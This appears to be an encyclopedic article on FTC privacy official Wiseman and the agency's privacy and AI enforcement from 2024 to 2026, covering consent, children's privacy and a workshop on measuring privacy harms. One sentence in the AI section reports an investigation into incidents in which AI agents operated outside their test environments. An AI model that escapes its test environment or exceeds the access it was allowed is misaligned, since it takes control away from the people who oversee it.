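At the advertising summit, Wiseman said that AI is a new tool but the old rules still apply to it. On this view, the FTC can act without a special AI law against a company whose system misleads or injures people, and he used the Rite Aid case as his example. But he did not think the old rules were enough. He said the lack of a comprehensive privacy law in the early years of the internet had allowed harmful ways of sharing information to develop, and he urged his audience not to repeat the mistake with AI.

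His most specific warning was about companies that change their terms of service to use customers' data for machine learning, or to sell it for that purpose. He called this "a concerning trend" and noted in The Record that the FTC had already brought cases over retroactive changes to privacy policies. He cited the 1Health.io genetic-testing case, which was not about training AI, so he was applying its reasoning to a new situation.

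Smalley had also asked about companies that openly announce a use of AI that differs from what their customers signed up for. Wiseman did not say whether an announcement would be enough. By his own argument about consent, it probably would not be if customers could refuse only by giving up a service they depend on. Yet the 1Health.io order relies on express consent, which is close to the notice and choice he had criticized.

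### Messages to industry

The blog post of 14 May 2024 was about cars that collect data on their drivers. It warned that location data is sensitive and that using sensitive data for automated decisions can be unlawful. It also said that the surest way for a company to avoid misusing data is not to collect it, as Smalley reported. In the same article, John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, called such posts "a warning to industry". EPIC excerpted the article as *FTC fires ‘shot across the bow’ at automakers over connected-car data privacy* (2024).

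Wiseman agreed that companies take note of these posts. He said the FTC puts out messages intentionally, to signal which current practices concern it. The car post supports this, since eight months later the FTC announced an action against General Motors and its OnStar service over the sale of drivers' location and driving data. The agency may already have been investigating the company when it published the post.

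A blog post has no legal force of its own, and Wiseman described the blog posts as guidance. That is a much weaker claim than the FTC made for the standard notices about old cases that it mailed to hundreds of companies. It later treated a notice as proof that the recipient knew its conduct was illegal. Holyoak objected to this practice of mailing notices and then using them as proof, which she called "backdoor rulemaking".

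He also advised the advertisers to review their safeguards, carry out audits and research, set benchmarks for the industry and hold themselves accountable. He warned them to take a broad view of health data. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, does not cover many fitness trackers and apps, but the FTC might still take an interest in them. His definition of health information included anything that helps a company infer a person's health, such as the products the person uses and the websites they visit.

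According to the Digital Advertising Alliance, Wiseman said that companies could reduce their chances of becoming enforcement targets by following the group's principles. The group had an obvious interest in reporting that. The reported message was also friendlier than that of Levine, who had told another industry audience that self-regulation of privacy had failed. But Wiseman summarized the law on deception as "Say what you do and do what you say", and a company that promises to follow a code and then ignores it has deceived its customers.

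His last known appearance of this period was at the IAPP Global Privacy Summit in Washington, which drew thousands of specialists in privacy, cybersecurity and AI governance, according to Mondaq (2025). On 23 April 2025 he was due to join officials from the Texas and Connecticut attorneys general's offices on a panel on how regulators conduct investigations. Orrick's *International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) Global Privacy Summit 2025* (2025) announced a discussion of what triggers an inquiry and what regulators wish companies understood about the process.

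The FTC had new leaders by then. The day before the panel, Holyoak told the same summit that the agency would enforce existing laws without stretching them. Mufarrige said at another event that the agency would concentrate on "actual, concrete harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Leaders to Prioritize Children’s Privacy, US Data Security* (2025). Wiseman had taken a broader view of harm at the advertising summit in 2024, where he said, while discussing Kochava, that the loss of privacy is a substantial injury in itself.

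## The privacy division under new leadership, 2025 and 2026

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, replaced Lina Khan as chair of the FTC in January 2025, and Wiseman kept his post. An organization chart that the FTC (2025) updated on 1 July lists him as associate director of the privacy division, under Christopher Mufarrige, the new director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection. The latest dated confirmation of his position is the FTC's *Biographies* for a workshop on 26 February 2026, which gives him the same title. There is no known report since then of a departure, a successor or a new job.

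His staying does not show that he agreed with the new leaders, since the commissioners still decided which cases to bring.

Most of his team stayed too. Hughes (2025), in *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts*, reported that the division lost four of its 48 full-time employees between mid-January and August 2025. That loss of about 8 percent was below the agency's average, though the figure doesn't show how experienced those four people were. In The Record's *'We're not trying to remake the economy'*, an interview from about February 2026, Suzanne Smalley told Mufarrige that the FTC had lost many experienced people, including some from the privacy division. He replied that the agency had hired a lot in the previous six months and had about nine openings, and that the previous administration had hired more people than it could sustain.

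### The end of the commercial surveillance rulemaking

In 2024 Wiseman's staff were still reviewing comments on the commercial surveillance rulemaking, which the new leadership later abandoned. A footnote in Mufarrige's *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* (2025) lists it among the AI-related rulemakings the Commission had "shuttered". When a reporter asked Mufarrige after the speech whether anything in the proposal was salvageable, he just shook his head, according to AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* (2025).

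His first reason was legal. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, and he accused Khan's Commission of treating Section 5 as if it were one. He wanted the FTC to concentrate on narrower laws, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which gives parents control over the data companies collect from children under 13. He wanted the agency to use Section 5 only where a practice undermined consumers' choices or evidence showed that the practice's harms outweighed its benefits.

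He also had an economic reason. Many online services are free because companies earn money from users' data. He told AdExchanger that charging for these services instead would be a regressive tax, because poorer people might be unable to pay. The strength of this argument depends on how much more targeted advertising earns than other advertising. Most of the studies in his footnotes report large gains from targeting, but one suggests that targeted ads bring in only 4 percent more revenue than ads matched to the content of a page.

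Mufarrige's speech conflicts most directly with Wiseman's 2024 argument about consent. Mufarrige accepted that vague, hidden or overwhelming notices were a real problem, and he promised to investigate companies that used them. But he wrote that when consumers unambiguously agree to specific terms, and the company does what they expected, there is "by definition" no privacy harm. That definition excludes an employee who accepts monitoring software because her job requires it, though she may have been harmed under Wiseman's reasoning.

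### Cases instead of rules

Commissioner Mark Meador described the new approach at IAPP's 2026 summit. He said the FTC would deal with harm case by case rather than write rules in advance for everybody (Duball, 2026, *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement*).

Hours earlier, the FTC had announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group Americas. The agency alleged that they had shared users' data with an unrelated company without consent and had taken extensive steps since 2014 to conceal it. The remedy was much lighter than the payments and deletion orders in earlier FTC cases over broken privacy promises. The settlement forbids the two companies to misrepresent their data practices, which the law already forbade, and includes no fine or other corrective measure.

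The agency also continued the Kochava lawsuit until the 2026 settlement. When Smalley asked him about data brokers, Mufarrige cited that case and 13 letters he had sent to companies about a law that protects Americans' data from foreign adversaries. But she wrote that he had started no new enforcement against data brokers.

In June 2026, Swift and Vasant wrote in *Ferguson says FTC poised for jump in US privacy enforcement* that the agency's privacy enforcement had slowed dramatically since the end of the Biden administration. Ferguson told them that reporters would have "a hard time keeping up" with the new cases in the second half of the year. He also discussed the SECURE Data Act, a bill that would make the FTC and the state attorneys general the main enforcers of privacy law. If it passed, he would probably move privacy work, including that of Wiseman's division, out of the Bureau of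 Consumer Protection and into its own bureau.

The new leadership still pursued some general policy. In April 2026 the FTC began a rulemaking on price transparency in online grocery and food delivery, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Insights into the First Year of the Trump-Vance FTC* (2026). In August it proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing, the use of people's data to set the prices or offers they see, as described in WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The proposed statement is in some tension with Mufarrige's speech a year earlier, in which he criticized the Khan Commission for "backdoor-legislating" through settlements, blog posts and policy statements.

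The pricing plan, which relied on disclosure, drew criticism from opposite directions. Palomarez (2026) objected from the business side in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg* that it continued Khan's style of regulation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* that the FTC should go beyond disclosure and limit harmful uses of personal data, a position close to the "substantive protections" that Wiseman had defended.

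### Children's privacy

Wiseman discussed the new priorities at an online IAPP meeting on 21 January 2026. He said that children's privacy would remain a top priority (Hughes, 2026, *Children's online privacy enforcement remains top priority, US FTC's Wiseman says*).

Much of his talk concerned the amended COPPA rule, which companies had to follow by 22 April. The amendment requires companies to get a parent's separate, verifiable consent before passing a child's data to third parties. Wiseman said this gave parents "the option, to say no", as quoted in IAPP's *FTC shares insight into its children's privacy priorities*. The rule also limits how long companies may keep children's data. So data minimization, which he had promoted for consumers in general, continued to apply to children, where it rests on a specific statute. Mufarrige told Smalley that these limits were important but that parents'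 control was the central issue.

The FTC brought several children's cases in 2025, including a $10 million settlement with Disney. Wiseman told his audience to watch recent complaints and orders because they "signal the commissioners' priorities at the time". He had given similar advice about the agency's blog posts in 2024, under different commissioners. One of the cases he discussed, a $20 million settlement with the video game company Cognosphere, predated Ferguson's chairmanship.

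He also said his division would help enforce the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Justice Department handles the criminal provisions, and the FTC makes sure that platforms let people request removal and respond within 48 hours. Wiseman promised that the FTC would be ready "on day one". In May 2026 the agency wrote to a dozen websites about their obligations, and Ferguson had by then obtained an extra $10 million from Congress for the work, Swift and Vasant reported.

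The agency had also taken up age verification. It announced that it would not enforce certain parts of COPPA against companies that check users' ages without first getting a parent's consent. Mufarrige argued that a company can't protect children until it knows which users are children. However, checking ages usually means collecting more information, which conflicts with the FTC's 2024 advice to carmakers. In January Wiseman called the technology "really emerging" and said the agency wanted to hear from a range of people about it.

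### Artificial intelligence

A week after Wiseman's talk, Mufarrige told a privacy conference that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the rules the FTC was preparing (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). The previous month the FTC had set aside its 2024 consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Ferguson had dissented from that order as a commissioner, arguing that the tool also had lawful uses and that the FTC shouldn't punish its maker because some customers might use it to deceive people. The agency also cited the president's AI Action Plan, which tells federal agencies to roll back decisions that hinder innovation.

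The FTC continued to sue companies that lied about AI. In a speech, Mufarrige gave the example of Workado, which claimed its tool could tell with nearly 99 percent accuracy whether AI had written a text, although it did no better than a coin flip. This fits Wiseman's 2024 view that existing rules cover AI. But Wiseman also thought those rules were insufficient, while Mufarrige told Smalley that the FTC should not substantively regulate AI.

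By the fall of 2026, the FTC was applying existing law to the largest AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The investigation reportedly concerned consumer data and incidents in which AI agents had operated outside their test environments. No source connects Wiseman to the investigation.

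### The workshop on injuries and benefits

The unfairness test weighs injury against benefits, so an agency that wants evidence for every case needs a way to measure both. The workshop on 26 February 2026 addressed this subject, following up a similar event in December 2017. According to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits* (2026), Ferguson asked how to put a value on personal data, how to identify harm when people don't know what companies do with their data, and how to make decisions that courts will uphold.

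The agenda for the FTC's *Workshop on Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* lists Wiseman and Daniel Wood, an FTC economist, as moderators of the first of five panels. The panelists were Alessandro Acquisti and Catherine Tucker of MIT, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Ginger Jin of the University of Maryland. A moderator puts questions to the speakers, so their arguments are not evidence of Wiseman's own views.

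The FTC's *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy Presentation Slides* describe three attempts to measure harm that Collis presented. The first used an experiment that Facebook has run since 2013, in which a random 0.5 percent of users see no ads and don't know it. Collis and his coauthors asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The average was $31.95 among users without ads and $31.04 among users with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The study could easily have missed a difference of less than about $3. It also measured how people feel about seeing ads, not the harm from the data collection behind them.

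In his second study, people put a median price of $750 on their social media data, but a quarter of them wanted more than $10,000. In the third, 40 percent of Americans were willing to pay an average of $25 for a year of privacy from data brokers. The studies cover different data and also measure different things, since the $750 is what people would demand to give up their data and the $25 is what they would pay to protect it. Wood listed the gap between these two kinds of measure among the problems of privacy economics. In enforcement, the choice of measure could determine how much harm the FTC finds. Collis advised against focusing on the absolute dollar figures.

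Tucker argued that the harm depends on context. She was most worried about data that has large economic consequences, affects other people and stays relevant for a long time. A leak of her genetic data, for example, could affect her sister's health insurance as well as her own, decades later. Acquisti doubted that prices could account for every harm. He said that privacy harms are often intangible, and that an approach based on consumers' rights might better address harm to people's dignity.

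In a separate talk, Wood showed that using averages can understate harm. For example, a free service might promise not to share data and then sell it. This injures people who value the service less than their privacy, because they would have stayed away if they had known. If the value people place on the service is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and everyone values their privacy at $10, then 10 percent of users are injured by an average of $5, or 50 cents per user overall. If half instead value their privacy at $20 and half at nothing, the average is still $10, but 20 percent of the first half are injured by an average of $10, which doubles the total harm to $1 per user across all users.

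Other speakers stressed the downsides of protecting privacy. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, discussed car insurers that track how their customers drive and charge safer drivers less. California bars insurers from setting prices this way. He cited research suggesting that tracking can cut fatal accidents by up to 30 percent, and calculated that this would save 1,200 lives a year in California. But at least some of that research covered drivers who had chosen to be tracked, and he assumed the same effect on everyone. He also argued that data minimization laws can make facial recognition less fair, because developers who are barred from labeling images by race can't check whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups. The FTC had faulted Rite Aid for never attempting that kind of check.

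Kelley Drye's *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop* (2026) noted that most of the speakers were economists and several were known skeptics of strict privacy regulation. It described the advertising panel as almost entirely about benefits. That seems too strong, since one panelist, Cristóbal Cheyre of Cornell, presented slides describing the evidence on whether consumers gain from targeted ads as mixed and inconclusive.

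In *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Injuries & Benefits*, Mufarrige (2026) said that looking at injuries alone, or speculating about them without evidence, ignored the law's requirement to weigh them against benefits. Two advocacy groups, EPIC (2026) and the Open Technology Institute, told the FTC the same day that it already defined injury too narrowly. They said that data practices often cause delayed or diffuse harm, such as discrimination, loss of control over personal information, or a reluctance to speak freely. The law does require weighing injuries against benefits, but these harms are the hardest to quantify, so a strict demand for figures would tend to exclude them. In practice, the FTC had not been that strict. Kelley Drye pointed out that the agency still alleged unfairness in recent data security cases where nobody could calculate the injury precisely.
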